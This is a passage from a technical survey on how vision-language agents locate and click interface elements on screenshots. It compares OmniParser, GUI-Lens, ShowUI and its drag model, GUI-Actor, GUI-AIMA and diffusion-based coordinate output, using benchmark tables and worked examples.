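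The reported gain from descriptions is probably inflated. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the captioning model on 7,185 examples made from ScreenSpot's own screenshots, so it had already seen icons from the test. GPT-4o wrote the training descriptions without using the benchmark's answers, but the captioning model would probably describe unfamiliar icons less well. SeeAssign has the same problem, since its screenshots also come from ScreenSpot. Without descriptions, OmniParser scored 58.4% on ScreenSpot, higher than SeeClick's 53.4% and CogAgent's 47.4%.

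GPT-4V chose correctly in 94% of SeeAssign tasks, where the target always had a box, but averaged 73% on ScreenSpot. Missing or badly drawn boxes probably account for much of the difference.

### Mind2Web, with and without HTML

Lu and colleagues also used Mind2Web to compare OmniParser with agents that read the page's HTML. The table gives the share of steps each method got right. The figures for fine-tuned FLAN-T5-XL, a text model that chooses elements from HTML, and for GPT-4V with marks come from SeeAct's paper. GPT-4V with marks was tested on only 30 tasks in each group.

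| Method | Uses HTML | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V choosing marks drawn from HTML | Yes | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 36.2% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4V choosing from a list of HTML elements | Yes | 40.2% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4V with OmniParser | No | 39.4% | 36.5% | 42.0% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on Mind2Web | Yes | 53.5% | 41.1% | 38.9% |

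OmniParser uses only the screenshot, yet it did better than GPT-4 reading HTML in all three groups and better than GPT-4V with a list of HTML elements in two of them. However, the fine-tuned text model was well ahead on new tasks and somewhat ahead on new websites. The test sets also differed slightly because the two teams cleaned the data separately. Lu and colleagues list 32.7% as GPT-4V's score with marks on new websites, but the SeeAct paper gives that score for choosing from a list and 13.9% for marks.

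On AITW, the Android dataset, OmniParser scored 57.7% without training on it. GPT-4V with boxes from IconNet, a specialised Android icon recogniser, scored 53.0%. SeeClick scored 59.3% on the same split after training on AITW.

### How the pipeline fails

If the detector misses an element, GPT-4V has no correct number to choose. *Scalable Video-to-Dataset Generation for Cross-Platform Mobile Agents* (2025) found that OmniParser failed on about 8% of the paper's phone test cases and tended to miss home-screen icons and elements at the bottom of the screen. Lu and colleagues had trained the detector on web pages, which rarely look like a phone's home screen.

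A box can also be too large. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the task was to click the word "MORE", but the text recognition software put one box around a longer stretch of text that included it. GPT-4V picked the best box available, but OmniParser clicked the centre of that box and missed "MORE".

Descriptions can mislead GPT-4V because the captioning model receives only a small crop of each icon. It described a three-dot menu button as "a loading or buffering indicator", which is reasonable for three dots on their own, and GPT-4V then failed to find the button for more information. Repeated elements cause a similar problem. On a screen with seven alarms, each with the same kind of switch, GPT-4V chose the wrong switch when asked to turn on the 7:30 alarm.

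The marks can cause problems. Yang and colleagues found that a number can cover nearly all of a small region, so they moved such marks slightly to the side. GPT-4V can also link a mark to the wrong object. In one photograph, it gave the number of a backpack when asked for the person wearing it. It can also confuse numeric marks with numbers already in the image, so a calculator or spreadsheet would be difficult.

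Where the operating system supplies good element data, an agent can use OmniParser just to fill the gaps. *UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Windows agent that reads the accessibility tree, then runs OmniParser V2 on the screenshot. The agent discards any OmniParser box whose IoU with a control from the tree is above 10% and numbers everything that remains. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark of Windows tasks, tested its agent with marks from several sources, including the accessibility tree, the DOM and OmniParser.

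### OmniParser V2

Microsoft released OmniParser V2 in February 2025, with more training data for both the detector and the captioning model. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report in *OmniParser V2* that it is better at finding small elements. They also shrank the icon images given to the captioning model, which cut processing time by 60%. According to Microsoft, V2 takes an average of 0.6 seconds per screenshot on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The captioning model is now Florence-2, which has 230 million parameters.

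The main test was ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots with very small targets. GPT-4o scored 0.8% alone and 39.6% with OmniParser V2. Most of this gain came from text targets. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination scored 56.8% on text but only 11.6% on icons.

*ScreenParse* (Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the V2 detector drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 around 48.3% of desktop targets and 48.9% of phone targets in ScreenSpot. These figures understate how often OmniParser can click correctly, because a box can fit a target poorly and still have its centre on it. A box twice as wide and twice as high as a button, centred on it, has an IoU of only 0.25. The figures also probably leave out the text recognition software, which finds many of the text targets. Further training on densely labelled web pages raised the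 figures to 53.6% and 55.2%, but the detector still missed many elements or drew their boxes badly. In July 2026, Microsoft added a new detector based on the more recent YOLOv9-E.

### GUI-Lens: a list the model can ignore

GUI-Lens, published in 2026, keeps OmniParser's idea of listing the elements but doesn't require the model to choose one. It runs text recognition and GPA-GUI-Detector, which Salesforce fine-tuned from OmniParser. The VLM receives the screenshot and a list of up to 60 text items and components with their positions.

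The VLM then selects a part of the screen to look at more closely. GUI-Lens crops that part with an 8% margin on each side and enlarges it by a factor of up to five. The VLM can narrow the view again, up to eight times for most models, before it answers. It can answer with an item from the list or a point it chooses itself, so it can still click an element the detector missed.

At each stage, GUI-Lens marks the proposed crop or click on the image and uses the same VLM to check whether it fits the instruction. If the check fails, the search restarts from the full screenshot.

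Suppose the VLM chooses the area from (1200, 750) to (1680, 1020) for the Save button, and GUI-Lens enlarges it five times to 2400 by 1350 pixels. The button now measures 400 by 160 pixels instead of 80 by 32. If the VLM clicks (1700, 830) in this view, GUI-Lens converts the point back to the original screen:

- *x* = 1200 + 1700 / 5 = 1540
- *y* = 750 + 830 / 5 = 916

Fu and colleagues tested GUI-Lens on ScreenSpot-Pro with six general models, none of which they trained further:

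| Base model | Direct click | With GUI-Lens | GUI-Lens, text | GUI-Lens, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 87.9% | 94.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4% | 82.3% | 90.6% | 68.9% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 45.9% | 78.9% | 88.1% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.6% | 72.9% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.3% | 77.5% | 89.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.5% | 69.5% | 85.5% | 43.7% |

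The weakest models gained the most. Gemma-4-31B receives each screenshot at about 0.65 megapixels, less than a third of the pixels in a 1920 by 1080 screen, so small targets lose most of their detail before the model processes them. Cropping restores that detail. Icons remain harder than text for every model because the list rarely contains words that identify them.

Fu and colleagues removed one part of GUI-Lens at a time on a sample of 300 examples. Removing the list of text and components lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 14.0 points. Removing cropping lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 78.3% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 71.7% to 10.0%. The 10.0% figure probably exaggerates the effect of cropping, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 26.6% on the full benchmark by clicking directly. That direct test used the coordinate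 format that suited the model best, and Fu and colleagues found that changing the format alone can shift a model's accuracy by 30 to 50 points.

The extra steps take time, but a short version with at most two crops and no checking added about 10 points for GPT-5.5 and took only 1.27 times as long as a single click. On OSWorld-G, a grounding test with 1920 by 1080 screenshots, MiniMax-M3.1 improved only from 81.8% to 83.3% because it already clicked accurately at that size.

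The strongest models no longer benefit from GUI-Lens. On 100 ScreenSpot-Pro examples, GPT-6.1-Sol hit 96 targets by clicking directly and 95 with GUI-Lens, while GPT-6-Luna went from 82 to 80. Both models receive every screenshot at full resolution. GUI-Lens found two small targets that GPT-6.1-Sol missed when clicking directly, but missed three that it hit. In those three, the final step chose a similar-looking element in the enlarged view, such as the original file instead of its copy.

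## How does ShowUI turn a screenshot into an action with a small model?

Like CogAgent, ShowUI outputs coordinates directly, but it has about 2 billion parameters, while CogAgent has 18 billion. Researchers at the National University of Singapore and Microsoft released it in November 2024. They started from Qwen2-VL-2B, the smallest Qwen2-VL model, and looked for ways to train it on large screenshots with less compute. They also gave it one action format for phones, desktops and the web.

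### Finding patches that repeat

Much of a screenshot is plain background. Lin and colleagues find it from the pixels, without an extra network. They divide the image into patches and compare each patch with the one to its right and the one below. Two patches join the same group if their colours differ by less than a small threshold.

Union-find, a standard algorithm, does the grouping. It starts with every patch in its own group and merges two groups whenever it finds a matching pair. Each finished group is a connected component, in which a chain of near-identical neighbours links any two patches. Here is a small piece of a toolbar, with the patches numbered in reading order:

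| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1: white | 2: white | 3: white | 4: white |
| Row 2 | 5: white | 6: save icon | 7: print icon | 8: white |
| Row 3 | 9: grey | 10: grey | 11: grey | 12: grey |

Patch 1 matches patch 2 on its right and patch 5 below, which gives the group {1, 2, 5}. Patch 2 matches 3, 3 matches 4, and 4 matches 8, so the white group grows to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8}. Patches 5 and 8 don't touch, but the white row above connects them. The two icons match none of their neighbours and stay alone. The grey patches join from left to right, so the twelve patches form four components.

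The number of components depends on how busy the screen is. A Google search page with 1,296 patches has 291 components, while a text-heavy page from Overleaf, an online document editor, has 986.

### Skipping tokens without losing their positions

Averaging each component into a single token would be the simplest approach, but it would lose layout information. The toolbar would be reduced to four tokens, and the white one would stand for six places at once, so it could no longer mark the toolbar's edges. A wide, plain button would likewise shrink to one vector with one position.

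The background matters because the model uses it to work out where things are. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Where and How to Prune*, explain this from the way Qwen models encode position, which is to rotate each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its place. The attention score between a token at position *n* and one at position *m* is then:

score = *x*ₙᵀ *W*_qᵀ *R*₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ *W*_k *x*ₘ

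Here *x*ₙ and *x*ₘ are the two tokens' vectors, *W*_q and *W*_k are learned matrices, and *R*₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The rotation gives the model the distance between two tokens, but the model has to infer a token's place on the screen from its distances to the others. In one example, a Qwen model correctly placed a rectangle on the right of an image, but placed it in the upper left corner after the researchers removed all the background tokens.

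ShowUI skips tokens instead of merging them. During training, a random subset of the tokens in each component bypasses some of the self-attention layers, and the rest keep their original positions. A component with a single patch always keeps its token. If half the tokens in each larger component skip a layer, the toolbar keeps three white tokens, two grey ones and both icons, or 7 of 12. The print icon is still in row 2, column 3, with background tokens around it for reference.

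Lin and colleagues compared the options on ScreenSpot:

| Method | Average image tokens per layer | Training speed | Accuracy, all tokens at test time | Accuracy, fewer tokens at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1,344 | 1× | 70.8% | – |
| Merge each component | 853 | 1.6× | 42.3% | 34.7% |
| Skip tokens at random | 942 | 1.5× | 65.3% | 56.2% |
| Skip tokens within components | 947 | 1.5× | 70.4% | 64.9% |

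Skipping tokens within components lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot by 0.4 points, or about five of its roughly 1,200 items, which could be due to chance. Random skipping lowered it by 5.5 points, probably in part because it sometimes drops the only token that covers a small icon.

Accuracy also depended on which layers skipped tokens. It was 70.5% with skipping in every second layer, 65.7% in all 28 layers, 68.2% in the first 14 and 67.6% in the last 14. Raising the share of skipped tokens from one half to three quarters lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 68.3%. Lin and colleagues recommend one half, although their appendix lists three quarters as the training setting. The reported savings also differ, with 33% fewer tokens and a 1.4 times speed-up in the abstract, but about 30% fewer tokens and a 1.5 times speed-up in the ablation table.

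### Using fewer tokens after training

As the last column of the table shows, ShowUI is most accurate when it processes every token at test time, so the saving applies mainly to training. *AQuaUI* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on five grounding benchmarks. With ShowUI's token selection switched on at test time, ShowUI-2B used 28% fewer image tokens but lost 5.0 points of accuracy on average. It also took 0.07 seconds longer per answer, because selecting the tokens took more time than the shorter sequence saved.

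AQuaUI needs no training. It cuts the screen into squares and keeps dividing each one into quarters while its area times the variance of its grey values is above a threshold. Plain areas stay in large squares, while icons and text end up in small ones. AQuaUI then keeps one token from the middle of each square, with its original position.

On three sizes of Qwen3-VL, AQuaUI removed about 30% of the tokens and lowered scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points. It saved 0.23 seconds per answer on the 32-billion-parameter model but no time on the 2-billion-parameter one. On ShowUI-2B, AQuaUI lowered the score by 4.7 points, almost as much as ShowUI's own token selection did. Much of the smaller loss on Qwen3-VL therefore seems to come from the model itself, and Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that its way of encoding positions is more robust.

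Ouyang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FocusUI*, a paper that shares two authors with ShowUI, also take the instruction into account. They first give each patch a weight based on the number of patches *n* in its component:

*w* = 1 / max(1, ln(*n* + 1))

In the toolbar, each icon has a weight of 1, each grey patch 1 / ln 5 = 0.62 and each white patch 1 / ln 7 = 0.51. The training score combines this weight with the share of the patch that lies inside the target's bounding box:

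*S* = 0.8 × overlap + 0.2 × *w*

If the instruction is "print the document" and the box exactly covers patch 7, the print icon in that patch scores 1.0, the save icon 0.2, the grey patches 0.12 and the white patches 0.10. A small network learns to predict these scores from the screenshot and the instruction, and the model keeps only the highest-scoring tokens.

FocusUI also replaces each gap left by dropped tokens with one marker token at the position of the gap's last patch. Keeping the best half of the toolbar, patches 6, 7 and 9 to 12, would leave gaps at 1 to 5 and at 8. The markers would go at 5 and 8, so the sequence would have eight tokens.

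The markers made a large difference on ScreenSpot-Pro. A 3-billion-parameter test model scored 40.9% with all its tokens, 29.2% with half dropped, and 42.3% with half dropped and markers in the gaps. For the full 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only 30% of the tokens cut the time per answer from 1.75 to 1.22 seconds but lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.1%.

Anthropic, by contrast, lets its newer models use more tokens per image. According to its *Vision* documentation, each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the limit per image is 1,568 tokens for older models and 4,784 for Claude 4.7 and later. The older models shrink a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819 pixels, which takes 1,560 tokens, while the newer ones process it at full size with 2,691.

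### Actions as structured text

Devices differ in the actions they allow. Phones have a home button and web pages don't, and in ShowUI's training data, a web page scrolls in two directions but a phone screen scrolls in four. Lin and colleagues write every action in JSON, a text format with named fields. A click on the Save button from the earlier sections could look like this:

`{'action': 'CLICK', 'value': 'Save', 'position': [0.80, 0.85]}`

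For a typing action, the value field holds the text to type, and the position does not apply.

The prompt also contains a short guide, which Lin and colleagues call a README. It lists the actions available on the device, what each one does and which fields it needs. They intended the model to learn to follow the guide instead of memorising a fixed set of actions, so that it could handle actions not in its training data. They did not test the model without the guide, so how much the guide helps is unknown.

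### Putting past screenshots and actions in one sequence

To choose the next step in a task, a model needs to know what has already happened. Because a list of past actions leaves out what the screen looked like and past screenshots leave out what the agent did, ShowUI's input alternates between the two, with each past screenshot followed by the action taken on it, up to the current screen. Lin and colleagues included two past steps. For web tasks, they suggest leaving out the old screenshots to save computation, because the page often changes little between steps.

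ShowUI learns to locate elements from training examples that put many instructions and answers after a single screenshot. A screenshot takes about 1,300 tokens, while an instruction or an answer often takes fewer than ten. The web screenshots contain 26 elements on average, so training on each element separately would take roughly 34,000 tokens per screenshot, compared with about 1,800 for all of them together. Accuracy rose faster with the combined format.

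The next table shows the effect of including past screenshots. The first three columns of results come from models fine-tuned on each benchmark's own data. MiniWob is a set of simple web tasks in a live environment, and the other two tests use recordings.

| Test | Qwen2-VL-2B | ShowUI, past actions only | ShowUI, past actions and screenshots | ShowUI, not fine-tuned on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
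| AITW | 67.2% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 35.9% |
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 33.2% | 36.9% | 37.2% | 18.6% |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 27.6% | 34.2% | 35.1% | 16.8% |
| Mind2Web, new subject areas | 30.7% | 34.1% | 35.2% | 21.4% |
| MiniWob | 66.8 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 27.1 |

The AITW scores use Cheng and colleagues' stricter split, so they are not comparable with CogAgent's.

Past screenshots added 1.7 points on AITW and about one point or less on Mind2Web. Lin and colleagues suggest that the screenshots help more on phones because phone tasks often switch between apps. But the largest gain on AITW, 5.2 points, came in the "Single" part, which has the shortest tasks, so app switching can be only part of the explanation.

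A newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, gained more from seeing more history. When Li, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same AITW split, including up to four past screenshots raised accuracy from 64.5% to 70.4%. It also raised the computation per step from 4.2 to 14.9 trillion operations. Storing the vision encoder's output for each screenshot, instead of recomputing it at every step, cut that total by 31.5% and changed accuracy by only 0.05 points. In a separate test, dropping a random half of the tokens from past screenshots lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

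Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents*, shrink older screenshots more than recent ones because they found that models attend mostly to the last one or two. With four past screenshots and 40% of the usual tokens, their formula gives the newest 67% of its normal tokens and the oldest 13%, which shrinks the oldest to about 37% of its width and height. On AITW, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 69.4% with this method, compared with 69.5% with full-size screenshots.

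Without fine-tuning, ShowUI beat a fine-tuned Qwen-VL on Mind2Web, but on MiniWob it scored 27.1 to Qwen-VL's 48.4. Mind2Web uses recorded tasks, so every step starts from the correct screen, whatever the model did before. MiniWob runs live, so a wrong click can lead to a screen unlike any in the training recordings, and the model has to recover from it. Lin and colleagues concluded that training on recordings is not enough and proposed reinforcement learning in live environments as the next step.

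### What 75.1% on ScreenSpot shows

ShowUI hit 75.1% of ScreenSpot's targets, slightly more than OmniParser with GPT-4V (73.0%) and far more than SeeClick or CogAgent. Lin and colleagues trained it on 256,000 samples, fewer than were used for SeeClick or CogAgent, but chose them more carefully. Training took about two days on 32 Nvidia V100 processors and adjusted only 4% of the parameters.

Lin and colleagues report 9.3% for Qwen2-VL-2B before this training, which probably understates what the base model could do. Li, Zhu and colleagues measured 67% for the larger Qwen2-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-V2, a corrected version of the benchmark, and size alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. A mismatch in coordinate formats, like the one described in the first section, could explain part of it. Li, Zhu and colleagues also measured 76.7% for ShowUI on ScreenSpot-V2, close to the original result, but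 only 7.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Some of the failures that Lin and colleagues show come from ambiguous instructions, like the earlier "Sign in" example. For instance, "View my account" could refer to either of two profile links on the same page. Other failures, such as confusing the zoom icons, are visual errors.

### Dragging

ShowUI outputs a single point for a click, and most agents describe a drag by its start and end points. Two points are enough to move a file in a straight line, but not to rotate a picture along an arc or write a word by hand. In December 2025, Hu, Lin and Shou, from the same Singapore lab, published ShowUI-π, a 450-million-parameter model that outputs the cursor's whole path.

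ShowUI-π represents every action as a sequence of triplets (*x*, *y*, *m*), where *m* is the state of the mouse button, "down" or "up". A click is two triplets at the same point, (*x*, *y*, down) and (*x*, *y*, up). A drag is a longer sequence in which the button stays down until the last point.

The model generates these paths by flow matching, a technique common in robotics. It starts with random numbers in place of a path and gradually turns them into a real one by following a learned velocity:

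d*a* / d*s* = *v*(*a*, *s* | screenshot, instruction)

Here *a* is the unfinished path and *s* runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the finished path). In the best setting, the model predicts 20 points, carries out the first one and then takes a new screenshot. The training loss weights errors at the start and end of a drag ten times as heavily as errors in between. Without this weighting, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 10.5%.

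Hu and colleagues tested the model on ScreenDrag, their own benchmark of 505 drags, with 101 in each of five areas:

| Area | OpenAI Operator | Gemini-2.5-CUA | OpenCUA-7B | ShowUI-π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving files | 53.5% | 86.1% | 99.0% | 13.1% |
| PowerPoint | 9.9% | 20.8% | 5.0% | 22.9% |
| Premiere Pro (video editing) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Captchas | 0.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 55.9% |
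| Handwriting | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Overall | 13.3% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 27.0% |

ShowUI-π leads overall because of captchas and handwriting. Operator refused to solve captchas under its safety policy, and Gemini kept calling the wrong tool for handwriting, so some of their zero scores are weak evidence of how well they can drag. ShowUI-π is much worse at moving files, probably the most common drag in the test. It trained on 20,000 drags from the same five areas as the test, which matches each predicted position to the nearest state in a recording instead of running the real application. The results support generating whole paths, but the model is not yet a general replacement for predicting start and end points.

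Dragging also caused trouble for the lab's next system, which has a different design. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from a person's recorded demonstration of a similar task. GPT-4o plans the steps, and OpenAI's computer-use service carries out the clicks. The agent completed 217 of 361 desktop tasks based on OSWorld (60.1%). On a sample of 30 tasks, removing the demonstrations lowered its success rate from 63.3% to 36.7%. Its most frequent error was choosing the wrong element, especially among similar icons in crowded toolbars. It also often selected too much or too little text when dragging, which left stray characters behind.

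## In what forms can a model give a location?

SeeClick, CogAgent and ShowUI write a location as text, while OmniParser's VLM outputs the number of a box. Some newer models mark the target on the grid of visual tokens instead of writing a number. These models often score higher, but they usually differ in training data and base model too, so the most useful tests are the few that change only the form of the output.

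### Coordinates written as text

A language model writes a coordinate as it writes a word, one token at a time. If each digit is a token, the horizontal position 802 takes three choices: "8", then "0", then "2". Training uses the ordinary next-token loss:

loss = −Σ log *p*(correct token | screenshot, instruction, earlier tokens)

This loss ignores distance. Suppose the correct first digit is 8 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to 7 or to 1, although on a 1920-pixel-wide screen choosing 7 would move the click by 192 pixels and choosing 1 would move it by 1,344.

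The *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) describes two attempts to improve on plain-text coordinates trained with the ordinary loss. One spread part of the credit over neighbouring digits, so that the loss grew with the distance from the target. The other divided each axis into 1,000 intervals and gave each its own new token. The new tokens did badly because adding so many untrained tokens to a pretrained model could make training collapse. The team settled on plain text with the ordinary loss.

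Text coordinates are precise enough for most targets. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, one step on a 0-to-999 scale is about 3.8 pixels, so a 16-pixel icon spans about four steps. A click aimed at the centre can be off by two steps in either direction and still hit. But a visual token covering 28 by 28 pixels spans about seven steps each way, so the icon fills only about a third of it, or 8% if the software first halves the screenshot's width and height. To use the scale's precision, the model has to work out a position inside a single token.

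Pixel coordinates have no such step size, but on a large screen the model may have to write numbers bigger than any in its training data. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) gives the model extra tokens that state the pixel coordinates of known positions, like the labels on a map's grid lines, so the model can copy a nearby value and adjust it. The gains were largest on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screenshots are larger than the web pages used in training.

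### GUI-Actor: pointing with attention

*GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a model that outputs a special actor token instead of coordinate digits. Where a text model would write "click(x=0.802, y=0.848)", GUI-Actor writes "click" with the actor token in the brackets. A small added network, the action head, then compares that token with every visual token from the screenshot.

The head first applies a layer of self-attention to the visual tokens, so that patches of the same button can share information. It then turns the actor token into a vector *z* and each visual token *i* into a vector *z*ᵢ, both of length *d*, and computes:

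αᵢ = *z*ᵀ*z*ᵢ / √*d*

*a*ᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

The values *a*ᵢ add up to 1 and form a map of where the target probably is. For training, every patch that touches the correct bounding box gets an equal share *p*ᵢ, and all other patches get zero. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

loss = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ)

The Save button from the earlier sections touches six visual tokens, so each has *p*ᵢ = 1/6. If the model gives each of them 0.1 of its attention and spreads the remaining 0.4 over the rest of the screen, the loss is log(0.167 / 0.1) = 0.51. If it gives one of the six 0.5 and the other five 0.1 each, all of its attention is on the button, but the loss is still 0.24. Equal shares therefore train the model to cover the whole element, while a text model trained on one point learns to treat a click slightly to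 the side as wrong.

The map still has to be turned into a click, and the centre of the highest-scoring patch is a poor choice. The patch that overlaps the Save button most has its centre at (1540, 900) on the full-size screen, on the button's top edge, and the patch below it has its centre at (1540, 940), 8 pixels below the button. GUI-Actor therefore takes up to 20 of the highest-scoring patches, drops those with less than a fifth of the top score, and groups patches that share an edge. It then adds the weighted centre of each group to its list of candidate clicks. With equal weights, the six patches give (1540, 920), which is inside the button.

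For each candidate, a second small VLM, the verifier, receives a crop of the screenshot with a red circle at the proposed point and scores how well the point fits the instruction. GUI-Actor clicks the first candidate whose score passes a threshold.

To test the output form, the team trained three models from the same base, Qwen2-VL-7B, on the same million screenshots. The models that output text follow the recipe of Aguvis, an earlier agent.

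| Output | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Text, one point | 15.6% | 85.1% |
| Text, bounding box | 13.8% | 84.4% |
| Attention over patches | 40.7% | 88.3% |
| Attention, with the verifier | 44.2% | 89.7% |

Writing a full box did not help the text model, although a box carries more information about the target. The 25-point gap on ScreenSpot-Pro probably exaggerates the benefit of attention. The published Aguvis-7B scored 22.9% there, and two other text models built on the same base model, UGround-V1-7B and UI-TARS-7B, scored 31.1% and 35.7%. The retrained text models also peaked early on ScreenSpot-Pro and then got steadily worse, so their final scores are below their best.

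Another experiment suggests why attention helps. GUI-Actor scored 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro with the whole base model frozen and only the 103 million new parameters trained, while the unmodified Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.6% by writing coordinates. The base model evidently held much of the information needed to find the elements but could not turn it into coordinates.

Attention also gives several different candidates from one run. For the instruction "check shopping cart", GUI-Actor marked both the cart icon and a clickable "shopping cart" label. Most answers sampled from a model that writes coordinates as text were nearly identical, such as (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666).

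The main weakness is the patch size. According to *GUI-Actor*, icons smaller than about 10 by 10 pixels may be hard to detect in a 28-pixel patch, which is a particular problem in programs such as computer-aided design (CAD) software. The model in *MolmoPoint* (2026) addresses this by selecting a visual token, then using further tokens to refine the position within it.

### GUI-AIMA: training the attention that already exists

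A VLM already computes attention from its text tokens to the image, in dozens of layers with many parallel attention heads each. Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-AIMA*, train this existing attention to point at the target, with no added network. They put one special token, the anchor, after the screenshot and the instruction, so that it can draw on both. The map is a weighted sum over layers *l* and heads *h*:

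*â* = Σ *w*ₗₕ *A*ₗₕ

Here *A*ₗₕ is the anchor's attention to each visual token in one head. The weights *w*ₗₕ matter because many heads do work unrelated to locating things. To set them, GUI-AIMA finds the instruction token whose internal vectors are most similar to those of the image, and gives a head a high weight if that token attends strongly to the screenshot in that head. After training, using only the 30% of heads with the highest weights gave 53.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 53.8% for the full model and 38.1% for the 30% with the lowest weights.

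The loss is again a KL divergence, but the target shares are uneven. Each patch's share depends on how well it overlaps the box and how close it is to the box's centre. For the Save button, the top-centre patch gets 40% and the two bottom corners get 7% each, whereas an equal split would give each of the six patches 17%. The centre of the patches, weighted by these shares, is (1540, 912), which is well inside the button.

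Zhou and colleagues compared several attention-based designs on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the same 45,000 training samples:

| Design | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor | 87.4% | 36.0% |
| Attention from all instruction tokens, no anchor | 86.9% | 37.5% |
| Anchor, all heads weighted equally | 88.9% | 40.2% |
| Anchor, heads weighted by the chosen token | 89.4% | 42.1% |
| The same, with centre-weighted shares | 89.5% | 43.4% |

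GUI-Actor's added network has to learn from scratch, so a small training set puts it at a disadvantage. Part of GUI-AIMA's lead also comes from the labels. In a larger run with about 85,000 screenshots, labels with centre-weighted shares raised GUI-Actor's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 37.6% to 42.8%, while GUI-AIMA scored 49.8%.

Zhou and colleagues did not train a text-coordinate model on the same data, so their accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of the output form. On OSWorld-G, they measured 0.78 seconds per answer and 10.7 GB of memory for GUI-AIMA, compared with 1.14 seconds and 8.4 GB for writing coordinates. GUI-AIMA is faster because it writes fewer tokens, but it needs more memory because it has to store some of the attention values.

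GUI-AIMA often finds the right area but clicks slightly beside the target. In an analysis of its results on ScreenSpot-Pro, 306 clicks missed by no more than five patches, and 158 of those would have counted as correct if the target box had been one patch larger. A second pass on an enlarged crop corrects many of these misses.

### Filling in coordinates by diffusion

A diffusion language model also writes its answer as text, but it fills in a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. It guesses all the blanks at once, keeps the guesses it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and guesses again. Each guess can depend on the text on both sides, so the right edge of a box can influence the left edge.

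Kumbhar and colleagues adapted LLaDA-V, a diffusion VLM with 8 billion parameters, to write an action and a box. For the Save button, the finished answer would be `lclick [781, 833, 823, 863]`, with coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1000. They suspected that random blanks rarely teach the model how the two corners relate, so one version of the model fills in the action and the top-left corner, and another receives that corner and fills in the bottom-right one.

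LLaDA-V and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which generates text from left to right, were trained on the same 120,000 samples. The table gives click accuracy. VisualWebArena is a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaDA-V, one stage | LLaDA-V, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 81.9% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| ScreenSpot, web text | 83.0% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| ScreenSpot, web icons | 85.4% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
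| VisualWebArena | 87.2% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Seconds per answer | 1.1 | 3.0–3.4 | 4.2–6.5 |

The diffusion model was ahead only on Mind2Web, the one test whose training split it was trained on. These Mind2Web scores are not comparable with CogAgent's, because each instruction here asks for a single action.

Guessing tokens in parallel could save time, but the two-stage version needed 23 rounds, about as many as the 21 to 23 tokens Qwen2.5-VL wrote one by one. In an early test, cutting both the maximum number of rounds and the answer length from 64 to 32 roughly halved the time but lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.2%.

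The comparison is weak evidence about diffusion itself, because Qwen2.5-VL had already been trained to locate objects, while LLaDA-V had not and scored near zero on these tests at the start. More varied data also helped far more than the second stage did. Training on the full 120,000 samples instead of 7,000 from Mind2Web raised the one-stage model from 19.9% to 57.8% on web icons, and the second stage added 5.3 points.

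### ReLaViS: several searches over one screenshot

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*, built ReLaViS, which searches the screen in four steps before it clicks. Each step produces an attention map much as GUI-Actor does. The model then uses the map *s*ₜ to mix the visual tokens *v*ᵢ into one vector:

*z*ₜ = Σᵢ *s*ₜᵢ *v*ᵢ

This vector summarises the image features in the regions the model attended to, and it becomes the next input to the language model, so the next map depends on the previous one. The screenshot goes through the vision encoder only once, and the model makes no crops.

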